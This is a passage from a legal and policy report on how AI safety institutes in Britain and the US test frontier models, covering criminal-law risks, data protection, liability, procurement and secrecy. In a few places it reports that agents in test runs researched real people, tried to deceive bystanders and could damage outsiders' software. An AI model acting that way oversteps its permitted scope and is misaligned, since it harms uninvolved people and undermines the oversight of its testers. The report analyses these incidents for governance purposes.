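Testers need to take more care with a model's answers than with their own questions. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a model's detailed reply about a weapon could easily qualify. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and in 2019 Parliament added academic research as an example. A government tester has a strong excuse when working to an approved written plan, but a poor one for taking the transcripts home. The nearest American offence, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), covers teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, but it requires intent or knowledge that the teaching will be used for a crime, so it does not cover ordinary testing.

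Export controls can apply even if nobody ships anything. Under Britain's Export Control Order 2008, e-mailing controlled technical information abroad can require a licence. The US Export Administration Regulations go further by treating the showing of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (15 C.F.R. § 734.13). Published information is largely free of these controls, but the results that worry testers most are unpublished. Governments have some exemptions, but these don't necessarily cover a university or company working for one. An institute should therefore resolve any licensing questions before it hires a foreign chemist or promises to share results with a partner abroad.

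The rules get much stricter when a study moves into a laboratory, for instance to test whether volunteers can carry out a procedure with a model's help. In Britain, Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires the occupier of a site to notify the Secretary of State before keeping or using listed pathogens and toxins. American laboratories, including federal ones, must register under 42 C.F.R. part 73 to work with dangerous "select agents". Britain's Chemical Weapons Act likewise binds the Crown, whose employees can be convicted under it even though the Crown itself can't. Testers can avoid most of these duties by using a harmless organism or chemical that requires the same skills.

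### Child sexual abuse material

An official who tests whether a model can generate indecent images of children risks committing a serious crime, even if they mean well. Under section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978, anyone who makes an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child can go to prison for up to ten years. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, whatever its origin, so a realistic AI image counts. In *R v Smith and Jayson* (2002) the Court of Appeal held that making such an image requires a deliberate act by someone who knows that the result is, or is likely to be, indecent.

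A tester who asks a model for an abuse image, to check whether its safeguards work, commits the full offence if the model produces one. If the safeguards hold, a prosecutor could still argue that the request was an attempt. Keeping a generated image as evidence may be a separate offence under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of drawings and other images that would not pass for photographs.

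Section 1B of the 1978 Act provides a defence for someone who needs to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others for the intelligence agencies. Section 214 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* added one for Ofcom, the communications regulator. UK AISI has no defence of its own. Its staff could argue that they test models to prevent crime, but they would have to prove that making the image was necessary, and no court seems to have considered the argument for an AI test. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution, which makes one unlikely, but an institute can't reasonably ask a junior researcher to rely on that.

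This was a practical problem for UK AISI because in February 2025 Kyle had named child sexual abuse as part of its criminal misuse team's work. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

#### The British testing defence

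The government's Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of image generators, but on 12 November 2025 ministers proposed replacing it with a wider one. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office acknowledged that the law prevented companies from testing whether their models could produce abuse material, or exposed them to significant legal risk for doing so. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, Lord Hanson explained that the new version would also cover advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Two weeks later, he warned the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for images they created, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

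The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under section 111 of the Act, the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the offences listed in section 112, which include the 1978, 1988 and 2009 offences above.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets the government create the defence. For a tester to use it,

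- the Secretary of State must consult the Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their competence;
- both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*;
- the Secretary of State must then authorise the tester, probably with conditions.

By late August 2026 there was no sign of any regulations made under the power, so the defence did not exist. Anyone planning a test should check whether that has changed.

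The Act does not mention UK AISI either. The Home Office's memorandum says that the Secretary of State could authorise someone in the Home Office or another government department, which would cover the institute in either its old department or its new one. An authorisation would have to name the department or individual staff, in wording that would still apply after the next reorganisation.

The power is well designed in some ways. Ministers can approve new testers without returning to Parliament each time, and they can suspend or withdraw an approval. The regulations may provide for fees and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. These terms seem fair, since approved testers may do something that carries a long prison sentence for everyone else. The weakness is the delay. Nine months after the government told Parliament that testing had to be continuous, the testers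 still had no defence.

Section 72 of the same Act, which was not yet in force by late August, will add another risk when it takes effect. It makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating abuse images. Ministers have said that they are not targeting ordinary AI developers, and a general-purpose model is not made for this purpose. But a researcher who retrained one to find out how much worse it could become might well count as having adapted it. The section has its own defences for crime prevention, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, but again none that names UK AISI. Section 112 includes the new offence, so the testing regulations could cover it.

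#### What testers can do in the meantime

US federal law is hardly more helpful to testers. Possessing child pornography is an offence under 18 U.S.C. § 2252A, and § 2256(8) defines the term to include computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It applies only to possession, so it wouldn't protect a programme of repeated tests. When Britain proposed a general defence for testers, Congress had not enacted one.

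Testers can still learn a good deal without making an image. They can

- compare a model's training data with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, working with an organisation that lawfully holds them;
- study written refusals with image generation switched off, so that nobody makes an image or intends to;
- ask the police, who have the crime-prevention defence, to run any test that could produce one.

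Testing with text carries less legal risk than testing with images, but section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess advice about sexually abusing children. Having a legitimate reason is a defence. None of these methods fully replaces a direct test, because a model can combine innocent things it has learned into something illegal, and this is the best argument for making the regulations soon.

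### Personal data and studies on people

A model can reproduce personal details from its training data, and an agent can gather new ones online. Both are personal data under the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, and saving a transcript that contains them counts as processing. In the July runs, an agent unexpectedly researched real people, and its logs presumably recorded what it found. Knowingly or recklessly obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it can be an offence under section 170 of the Act.

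Government departments have to comply with the Data Protection Act 2018, apart from exemptions such as the national security exemption in section 26. Article 6 of the UK GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a public task, and section 8 of the Act counts a government department's functions as public tasks. The institute therefore needs to be able to identify the function its processing serves, which is another reason to have its legal authority in writing. It should assess the risks before a project starts, use invented people in its prompts where it can, and delete stray personal details from its logs.

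Most duties under the US Privacy Act of 1974, 5 U.S.C. § 552a, apply only to records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. They will therefore cover a database of volunteers, but often not test transcripts that nobody searches by name.

Studies on volunteers also need ethics review, which is a legal requirement in some places and a matter of policy in others. If NIST measured uplift by giving one group a chatbot and another a search engine, the federal rules on human subjects, which the Commerce Department has adopted as 15 C.F.R. part 27, would generally require an independent board to review the plan and the volunteers to give informed consent, although some low-risk studies are exempt. Asking the same questions of ten or more members of the public can also require White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and getting that approval takes months.

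Britain has no single statute of this kind. Parliament has made ethics approval compulsory for certain research, such as clinical trials and intrusive studies on adults who can't consent, but the institution or funder mostly decides whether a persuasion experiment on healthy adults needs it. UK AISI could lawfully run many such studies without a committee, but this would be unwise, especially as universities and journals expect approval. Committees should also start asking about bystanders. Nobody thought of the people whom the July agents tried to deceive as research subjects, and those people had no chance to refuse.

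### Who answers for harm to an outsider

Suppose a British test damages a small company's software and the company loses a week's trade as a result. Section 2 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the Crown liable for wrongs committed by its servants, and the company would normally sue the responsible department. The institute changed departments in the same month as the July runs, so a claimant might not know which department was responsible. Under section 17 of the Act, anyone in reasonable doubt can sue the Attorney General.

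The company would then have to prove negligence. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018) the Supreme Court confirmed that public bodies generally owe the same duty as private people to avoid causing harm by their own acts. The department could hardly argue that the agent was an independent wrongdoer, because the department's staff started the run and gave the agent its tools. But English courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss in negligence, and it is doubtful whether damaged data counts as damaged property, so the company could prove that the testers were careless and still recover nothing.

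An American claimant would use the Federal Tort Claims Act, under which the United States accepts liability for negligence by its employees. The Act has a large exception, in 28 U.S.C. § 2680(a), for decisions that involve discretion and policy, and choosing how realistic to make a test may well be such a decision. In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), however, the Supreme Court held that the exception does not apply when an official ignores a mandatory rule. An agency that writes a binding rule against open internet access and then breaks it is therefore easier to sue than an agency with no rule at all. This discourages agencies from writing such rules, though a responsible institute will write them anyway.

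If a British test harms an American, as could easily happen on a platform like GitHub, the victim may have to sue in Britain. In *Doe v Ethiopia* (2017), a US federal appeals court threw out a claim that Ethiopia had used spyware on a man in Maryland. The court held that a foreign state keeps its immunity unless the whole wrong takes place in the United States.

The developer and any contractor could each be a defendant. In July 2025 DSIT awarded Rethink Priorities UK a £5 million contract for research and evaluations of cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). A contractor's involvement in the July 2026 runs would have changed the legal answers, but UK AISI conducted them in its own research environment, and nothing in its account suggests that a contractor was involved.

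| Possible defendant | What is settled | What no court seems to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | A unit without legal personality can't be sued in its own name | How a court would divide blame among the members of a network such as France's |
| The department or federal government | It can be liable for negligence by its employees | How much care a tester must take to contain an AI agent |
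| The individual tester | In Britain, personally liable for crimes and civil wrongs; in the US, 28 U.S.C. § 2679 bars negligence suits over official work | Whether an agent's unplanned act can count as the tester's own |
| The developer | Its contract with the institute can't remove an outsider's rights | Whether it owes outsiders a duty when it supplies a model without safeguards for a test |
| The contractor | Answers for its own negligence, and the US government does not accept liability for it under the Tort Claims Act | Whether a US contractor that followed orders shares the government's immunity when an agent exceeds them |

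Criminal liability also depends on who runs the test. Since 29 June 2026, under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act, a company or other corporate body commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. That applies to developers, contractors and most universities. It doesn't apply to most Secretaries of State, because they are corporations sole (offices that are legal persons in their own right). A contractor's board could face prosecution over a test that would not expose the department to it, so the board should ask to see the permissions before its staff begin.

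An institute can treat victims decently before the courts settle these questions. It can notify them quickly, as UK AISI did, preserve the logs and offer to pay for the clean-up. A British department can make such a payment without admitting liability, though it may need the Treasury's approval. If the procedure were agreed with the Treasury before the first risky test, a small company whose data was damaged would not have to establish that the data is legally property before being compensated.

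## Buying services, giving grants and hiring staff

A safety institute needs outsiders for much of its work, from recruiting volunteers for studies to attacking a model's safeguards. Few organisations can do the hardest parts, and some of those also work for AI developers. The institute usually wants to hire them quickly so that it has results before a model's release. Procurement law slows this down by making public bodies advertise contracts, treat suppliers equally and explain their choices, but it also makes favouritism harder and often lowers the price. UK AISI has no legal personality, so it buys through its department, under the department's ordinary procurement rules.

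### Routes to a contract in Britain

The main parts of the Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025. Procurements that began earlier stay under the old rules (Lexis+, *Practical guidance on direct awards under the Procurement Act 2023*), so departments have had to work with two systems at once. Most of the rules apply only above a threshold, which was about £139,000 including VAT for a department buying services in 2024.

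| Route | What the institute does | In its favour | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Advertises the contract and scores every bid against published criteria | Finds suppliers nobody in government knows, and leaves losing bidders little to complain about | Often takes months |
| Call-off | Buys from suppliers that a central purchasing body has already admitted to a list | Takes weeks, on standard terms | Specialists who are not on the list can't bid |
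| Direct award | Picks one supplier on a ground listed in the Act | Secures the only team able to do the work | No rival bids to test the price, and a risk of legal challenge |
| Research exemption | Commissions research for the public benefit outside most of the rules | Freedom to choose both the researcher and the method | Fewer duties to publish, and no use for contracts that include goods |
| National security exemption | Sets aside some or all of the rules | Keeps secret work out of public notices | Very little outside scrutiny |

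A framework is a list of suppliers and terms chosen in advance by competition, and a call-off is a single contract placed under it. A dynamic purchasing system is similar, but new suppliers can join at any time. DSIT has used both for UK AISI. For example, it bought penetration tests (authorised attacks) on the institute's computer systems through Cyber Security Services 3, a government dynamic purchasing system, according to DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute*.

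The Act makes competition the default, and the official *Guidance* on direct awards sets out the exceptions. A buyer may go straight to one supplier, for example, for the early development of something new, or because only that supplier has the necessary skills or rights and there is no reasonable alternative. Extreme urgency is another ground, but only if the buyer neither caused it nor could have foreseen it, so forgetting to replace an expiring contract doesn't count. The release of a new frontier model would rarely qualify, because such releases are foreseeable. An incident such as UK AISI's runs of July 2026 might qualify, but only for the work needed to deal with it.

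Direct awards have become more visible since the law changed. The department must first publish its intention to make one, which used to be optional, and then in most cases wait eight working days between announcing the award and signing the contract. *The Procurement Regulations 2024* (2024) also require it to explain the legal ground when it publishes the contract's details.

The quickest way to make a first purchase can slow down the next one. A buyer may award similar work directly to the same supplier for about five years, but only if it held a competition and announced this plan in the original tender notice. *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards* notes that this doesn't work after a framework call-off, which has no tender notice. An institute that expects a pilot study to lead to a bigger one should consider this before choosing the quickest route.

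Much of UK AISI's outside work looks suitable for the research exemption. According to the official *Guidance* on exempted contracts, the exemption covers pure and applied research, experimental development and prototypes, if the buyer intends a public benefit and the contract includes no goods or building works. It could cover a contract for a university to design a new way to measure deception. It would not apply if the contract also supplied the computers, and it might not cover routine work such as running a finished test on each new model. Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* records another public body openly using the exemption in 2026 for up to eight identical contracts. DSIT has often preferred call-offs, perhaps because they come with ready-made terms and a list of bidders.

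To use the national security exemption, the buyer must decide that security interests justify leaving out some or all of the rules. The Act doesn't define national security, but the guidance says it can include cyber-security. The guidance also strongly advises buyers to record their reasons, and rules out using the exemption for economic gain. A contract to write test questions about a particular nerve agent is a good candidate, because bidders would have to see classified material to price the work. Having "Security" in the buyer's name would not make a survey of public opinion on chatbots a good candidate.

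### What UK AISI bought, and how fast

DSIT's notices give enough dates to compare six contracts. The last column counts from each contract's start date, or from the signing date for Rethink Priorities and Prolific.

| Supplier | Work | Value | End of bidding to start | Wait for a public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentons | Legal advice | £1 million | 11 days | 7 days |
| Faculty | Mapping the safeguards of closed AI systems | £298,630 | 56 days | 2 days |
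| Smarter Society | Running a fund for new evaluations | £2.3 million | 12 days | 353 days |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research on cyber and autonomous abilities | £5 million | Not stated | 2 days |
| Prolific | Volunteers for studies | £5 million | Not stated | 28 days |
| RAND Europe | Methods for spotting AI risks to critical infrastructure | £348,959 | 31 days | 24 days |

Dentons could start quickly because it was already on the government's legal services panel. Bidding closed on 22 April 2024, DSIT chose the firm eight days later, and the work began on 3 May, according to DSIT (2024).

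The Smarter Society contract went almost as fast. DSIT valued it at up to £5.3 million and closed bidding at noon on 9 October 2024. DSIT (2025) records that the small company started on 21 October, for £2.3 million. DSIT classified the contract as research consultancy, but the job was to administer a fund the institute would use to pay outsiders to build evaluations. DSIT did not state how much of the money was for those outsiders and how much was for running the fund. With an intermediary like this, the public can see who runs the fund but not necessarily who does the research.

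These intervals slightly understate how long the process took, because they leave out the weeks officials spent writing a specification and waiting for bids. The budget year also added pressure, because the Smarter Society and Faculty contracts both ended on its last day, 31 March 2025, and any delay in choosing a supplier would have left less time for the work.

DSIT published the Smarter Society award exactly a year after bidding closed, and more than six months after the work was due to end. Government policy at the time was for departments to publish awards within 30 days. A late notice doesn't undo a contract, but this one came too late for an MP or a rival company to question the choice while DSIT could still change course. Most of the other notices appeared within a month, so the delay looks more like an administrative failure than a policy of secrecy.

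A notice published on time can still be hard to find. DSIT (2025) announced the Prolific contract under the title "5000000", apparently because someone entered the price in the title field. Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, lists a purchase worth about £64,000 under the title "Justification". The purchase was an outside review of how UK AISI assesses risk, the kind of contract that people might want to look up.

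The Prolific contract covers volunteers for about 20 studies of uplift and 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people. The uplift studies need an average of 200 people for four hours each. Most of the others need about 1,000 participants, but some could need 25,000. Recruiting so many people is a job for a specialist. DSIT received only two bids and listed price as its only criterion, which seems unwise for research that depends on attentive participants, unless the form omitted other criteria.

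Competition was much stronger for the contract that Rethink Priorities won. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, and gave quality 70 per cent of the marks, price 20 and social value 10. It had first estimated the contract at £2.5 million, half the final sum. The notice still describes the award as made without a prior call for competition, because DSIT used an existing purchasing system and the standard form had no better category. A count of uncompetitive awards based on that field alone would therefore be wrong.

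DSIT signed both £5 million contracts after the new Act took effect, but announced them on the old forms because it had awarded them through a purchasing system set up under the old rules. The Act's stricter publicity rules therefore did not apply to two of the institute's largest purchases.

### Reasons for direct awards

In March 2024, without competition, DSIT hired Turing Innovations, a company linked to the Alan Turing Institute, to have human experts test the security of models. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* says that only this company could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", which DSIT did not describe. The contract's value was originally below the main threshold. A later change raised it to £160,750, and DSIT then published a fuller notice.

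The department explained itself better a year later, under the new Act. UK AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) proposed to pay Mila, the Canadian research institute Bengio founded, £720,000 to employ the report's writers and production staff. DSIT argued that no other organisation would do because the minister had appointed Bengio personally and the writers should answer to him. That is a real reason, although the government had created the lack of alternatives by choosing him. DSIT published the proposal on 23 April 2025 and planned to sign no earlier than 1 May, which gave a rival about a week to object.

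The new rules don't guarantee a good explanation of the choice of supplier. In January 2026 DSIT signed a £10.5 million contract with the company that runs the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, for a new Centre for AI Measurement separate from UK AISI. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) justifies the choice by citing technical reasons and a lack of reasonable alternatives, but gives no further detail. One of the contract's performance targets is at least three research outputs a year, which a centre with that budget should manage easily. The laboratory's expertise in measurement may well make it the right choice, but DSIT could have briefly explained that.

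### A research framework that seems to have stalled

By early 2025 DSIT had a plan to make the institute's purchases easier. Its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) described a list of suppliers for frontier AI research, worth an estimated £19.5 million over three years. The list would have covered subjects including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, attacks on safeguards, criminal misuse, persuasion, autonomous systems and studies on people. Suppliers would have had to handle material marked official-sensitive.

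DSIT planned to meet suppliers online in February and to advertise the framework on 1 May. It also invited suppliers to apply for places at a networking event in London in March, to introduce them to UK AISI. According to DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025), attending would not put anyone on an approved list.

DSIT does not seem to have gone ahead with the framework. No later tender or award under its name has come to light, and the Rethink Priorities and Prolific contracts that summer went through the government's general purchasing system for AI. DSIT had warned that it was not obliged to proceed, and may have decided that the existing system was good enough. That would be a defensible view, since the cyber contract drew 18 bidders. A dedicated framework would still have let the institute settle ownership of results, secrecy and work for developers once, in terms that every supplier had to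 accept.

### Who owns the results

Dentons owns the intellectual property in the advice it wrote for UK AISI, and DSIT received a licence to use, transfer and sub-license it. This works well for legal advice, which the institute wants to use rather than sell, and the right to transfer the licence became useful when ministers moved the institute to another department. The order form makes the contract's subject matter confidential and legally privileged. The published form does not include the specification it refers to, so the public knows that the institute spent up to £1 million on lawyers but not which questions it asked them.

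The same clause would be a mistake in a contract for secret evaluations. A supplier that owned the test questions could sell them to a developer, which might train its next model on them. The institute should own those questions outright, or at least have the sole right to use them while they stay secret. It can be more generous with general software, because other testers will find faults in it and improve it.

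### Grants

The institute uses a contract to buy something for itself, and a grant to support someone else's work because the public will benefit. If a contractor doesn't deliver, the department can claim for breach, but a researcher whose honest experiment fails normally doesn't have to repay the grant money already spent on it. Procurement law doesn't apply to a true grant. However, a department that specifies a product, pays on delivery and keeps the result has bought something, even if the document is called a grant agreement.

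UK AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants, announced in 2024, paid for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of advanced AI, rather than on making the models themselves safer. The first phase offered up to £200,000 per project. Two parts of UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, ran the application process, with reviewers from outside the institute, and UK AISI made the final choice. The organisers kept the option of shortlisting partly by lottery, which saves time when there are many good applications and makes it harder for reviewers to favour people they know.

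Grant recipients keep the intellectual property but must make every reasonable effort to publish what they learn, and must release any software under an open-source licence. These terms suit work meant to build up a new field, but they rule out most secret tests, which an institute should buy under contract. Each project needed a leader based in Britain, though up to 30 per cent of the money could go to partners abroad.

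The AISI Challenge Fund was open to experts anywhere in the world. DSIT (2025) first advertised it in March 2025 on the website it uses to advertise contracts, listing the procedure type as "GRANT". Awards were between £50,000 and £200,000, a range DSIT (2025) repeated in July. Advertising grants there is a cheap way to reach companies that never look at academic funding calls, as long as they realise that the rules for grants differ from those for contracts.

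A grant to a business may count as a subsidy, because it can give the business an advantage over its competitors. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a business can receive up to £315,000 in small subsidies over three financial years with few formalities. Two £200,000 grants in that period would exceed the limit, so the institute should ask applicants what other subsidies they have received.

American law (31 U.S.C. §§ 6303–6305) divides awards into three types. An agency uses a contract to acquire something for its own benefit and a grant to support a public purpose. If it expects to be substantially involved in the supported work, it uses a cooperative agreement instead of a grant. An institute that wants to design experiments with a university would usually need a cooperative agreement. The law encourages competition for grants and cooperative agreements but does not always require it.

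### The congressional letter of December 2023

Within weeks of the US institute being announced, members of Congress raised concerns about its plans for research money. On 14 December 2023 the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, were the lead signatories of a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that they were worried about money going to outside organisations that might not be open about their research.

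They had in mind RAND, a research organisation with ties to the AI industry and wealthy technology donors, which NIST was planning to partner with. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that the letter criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for its planned grants, and accused outside AI safety groups of hiding behind secrecy. According to AIPressRoom, the letter also warned that experts disagreed about how to define and measure safety problems.

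NIST told reporters that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no decisions have been made". Its spokesperson did not say whether officials had told the committee's staff in November that they would work with RAND, according to a repost of the same article by technoartistsnews (2023). NIST promised to respond through the appropriate channels, but no formal written answer seems to have become public.

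The agency's short answer conceded the most important point, since an agency that has already chosen its partner has no need to explore a competition. The committee was right to press for one. When experts disagree about what counts as good research, the choice of researcher largely determines the kind of answer the agency gets, so the public needs to know the reasons for that choice. RAND might have won a competition anyway. Two years later, its European arm, RAND Europe, got the British infrastructure contract through a purchasing system with a deadline for bids (DSIT 2026). That process doesn't remove doubts about RAND's connections, but it gives DSIT a better explanation for choosing RAND Europe.

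In February 2024, NIST formed a consortium open to any organisation that had relevant expertise and signed its cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST can't pay partners under a CRADA, so it could work with many outside bodies without choosing which ones to fund.

### Suppliers with other clients

The people who know most about attacking frontier models are often paid by the companies that build them. Faculty, for example, announced in 2023 that it was a technical partner of OpenAI. In November 2024 it began DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) contract, which involved mapping the defences of selected closed AI systems and how attackers might get past them. DSIT valued the work at £298,630 in its second notice. In its summaries, DSIT did not name the systems or mention any precautions about Faculty's other clients. Faculty may have handled any conflict of interest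 properly, but outsiders can't check.

The American centre has a similar problem with Scale AI. Scale sells data to developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of the company in June 2025.

The Procurement Act gives less protection against conflicts of interest than its wording suggests. Departments must now prepare a conflicts assessment, and DSIT recorded that it had done so for Mila and the National Physical Laboratory. But these duties mainly cover people acting for the buyer, such as an official whose spouse works for a bidder. They do little to address a supplier whose best customer would like a favourable test result, so the institute has to deal with that in the contract.

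Under the Dentons contract, the firm and the department must agree how to manage conflicts for each piece of advice, including any that could arise later from confidential information the firm receives. This is sensible for a large law firm, whose clients change from month to month. DSIT redacted a special term that the conflicts clause refers to, so there may be stricter rules that the public can't see.

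A research supplier can do more damage than a law firm, because its judgement goes directly into the findings. The institute could ask it to

- name every AI developer it has worked for in the past two years and report new ones immediately;
- keep staff who test a company's model away from work for that company and its rivals;
- refuse related work from the developer for a fixed period after the test;
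- let the institute repeat a sample of the results.

A complete ban on working for developers would be simpler but would exclude many of the best candidates. A ban makes sense for a few contracts, such as one to judge whether a particular model crosses a danger threshold.

### Pay, clearance and staff conflicts

Procurement law doesn't apply when an institute hires someone as an employee. The exempted contracts *Guidance* points out that the law does apply to a contract with an agency that supplies workers, so an institute can't avoid competitive procurement by using agency staff.

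Pay is usually the first obstacle. A developer can offer a good researcher several times the salary of a senior official, along with shares that may become very valuable. UK AISI pays above the civil service scale by adding a technical allowance. In its 2025 job advertisements, the top package for researchers was about £145,000, including an allowance that made up more than half of it. In the United States, most federal pay scales stopped at just over $195,000 that year. Neither government can match the private sector, so institutes attract people with the work and access to models that outsiders can't see. Many of these people will leave after a few years, and founders should plan for that.

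Nationality and security clearance rules further reduce the number of people an institute can hire. An American can't normally join the British civil service, though under the Aliens' Employment Act 1955 a minister can certify someone with exceptional qualifications. The usual British clearance for access to secret material generally requires about five years' residence in the country. In the United States, only citizens can normally hold a clearance, and the checks can take many months. An institute that insists on clearance for every post will lose good candidates while they wait. It is better to require clearance only for staff who work on weapons or classified tests, and to have open research that new recruits can do until they are cleared.

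A department can come to rely on contractors it hired to fill a gap. In late 2025 DSIT paid Avella Security £98,736 for three months' work, during which the company was to pass on its cyber-security knowledge to a permanent member of staff (DSIT, 2025). The following June the department gave the same company a short-term contract for security and programme support at UK AISI, because the work needed "immediate continuity". DSIT published its intention to award the contract on 16 June, the award on 22 June and the contract's details on 6 July (DSIT, 2026). The new procedure therefore took about three weeks, even though the department already knew which company it wanted.

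An institute needs the knowledge that recruits from AI developers bring, but these recruits often hold shares or share options in the companies they leave. US law makes it a crime for an official to take part in a specific matter that would affect their own finances (18 U.S.C. § 208). An exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded shares, so it doesn't apply to shares in a private AI company. The official may also find it hard to sell those shares without the company's permission. Separate ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part.

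British civil servants have to declare relevant interests and follow their department's instructions about them, which may include selling shares. These rules are more flexible than the American ones and depend more on a manager asking the right questions. In either country, if a third of a small institute's chemists used to work for one developer, keeping them all away from that developer's models could leave nobody to do the test. The institute can let these chemists help design the tests, which are the same for every company, and have others judge the results.

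Departures can be just as difficult. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it now, and may take a rival's secrets to the new job. Senior British officials need approval for many outside jobs for up to two years after they leave, and most other officials for one year, but the government has little power over someone who ignores the conditions. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 207 bars former officials for life from representing a company to the government on specific matters they worked on, but doesn't stop them from taking a job there. An institute can add its own rule that staff must report job talks with a developer at once and stop testing its models. A few months of paid leave before the new job would protect rivals' secrets better, but it would need funding.

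### Advising other agencies on their purchases

An institute that knows how to test models can help the rest of government choose which ones to buy. On 18 March 2026 the US centre, then called CAISI, announced an MoU with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The MoU covers USAi, a platform on which federal employees can try out AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promised guidelines for assessing systems before agencies start using them, and tools to measure how well the systems perform afterwards.

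The centre supplies the methods and GSA does the testing. According to GSA, the centre will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and try models out in real federal work, and the two will write checklists for other agencies. GSA had earlier presented USAi as a way for agencies to explore models before deciding what to buy. For example, an agency might find that a model with excellent mathematics scores is poor at summarising benefit claims.

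This work gives the centre influence that it lacks as a voluntary tester. A developer can ignore the centre's advice about a model, but will take it more seriously if federal buyers use the same test. The work also fits the centre's place in an agency devoted to measurement and industry, and saves each department the expense of developing its own tests.

It also gives developers a new reason to be careful with the centre. A company that lends an unreleased model for national security tests may worry that the model's weaknesses will affect a sale, or that refusing to lend it will. A rival that has never shared anything could look better to buyers because the government knows less about it. The centre can reduce this worry by giving GSA methods instead of results, and by using different staff for the two jobs. It should ask the developer before passing on a finding from a pre-deployment test,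 unless the danger is too serious to wait.

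## Protecting secrets, publishing results and sharing them abroad

Testing a frontier model can leave an institute with the developer's trade secrets, test questions based on secret intelligence, and a result the public would want to know. Contracts and criminal law discourage officials from disclosing this material, while freedom-of-information law lets anyone request it. An institute should sort its information before a test starts, because a score that is harmless on its own may be dangerous if released with the questions that produced it.

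### Duties to keep secrets

A developer in Britain has some protection even without a signed contract. Under the law of confidence, someone who receives information in plainly confidential circumstances must not misuse it, and a court can order them to stop or to pay damages. The courts allow disclosure when the public interest in it is strong enough. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), the Court of Appeal let a newspaper publish a manufacturer's internal papers that cast doubt on a breathalyser used on drivers. A department that warned the public about a dangerous model could make a similar argument, but it would have to show why a private warning to the developer was not enough.

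Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, civil servants and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure about defence or international relations without authority. The maximum sentence is two years. Staff on loan from GCHQ face a stricter rule, because members of the intelligence services can be guilty without proof of damage. The House of Lords held in *R v Shayler* (2002) that a defendant can't plead the public interest. The 1989 Act doesn't cover trade secrets as such, but under section 2 of the National Security Act 2023 a person who leaks one for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years.

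American officials have more reason to worry about commercial secrets. Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and spend a year in prison. Protection for state secrets depends on classification, a formal decision under Executive Order 13526 that disclosure would damage national security. The order forbids officials to classify something to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. British classification markings are administrative policy, so stamping a report "secret" doesn't by itself exempt it from freedom-of-information law.

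### The tests for releasing information

The main law on public access to official information is called the Freedom of Information Act in both Britain (2000) and the United States (1966). Both acts normally give a public body 20 working days to answer a request.

| Interest | British test | American test |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrets | Section 43: the information is a trade secret, or release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests | Exemption 4: trade secrets, and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government |
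| Confidences | Section 41: someone else supplied the information, and they could win a claim for breach of confidence | No separate exemption |
| National security | Section 24: secrecy is required to safeguard national security. Section 23: the information came from, or relates to, a body such as GCHQ | Exemption 1: officials have properly classified the information |
| Other statutes | Section 44: another law prohibits release | Exemption 3: another statute requires or permits secrecy |
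| Internal advice | Sections 35 and 36: policy-making and the effective conduct of public affairs | Exemption 5: legal advice, internal deliberation and presidential communications |

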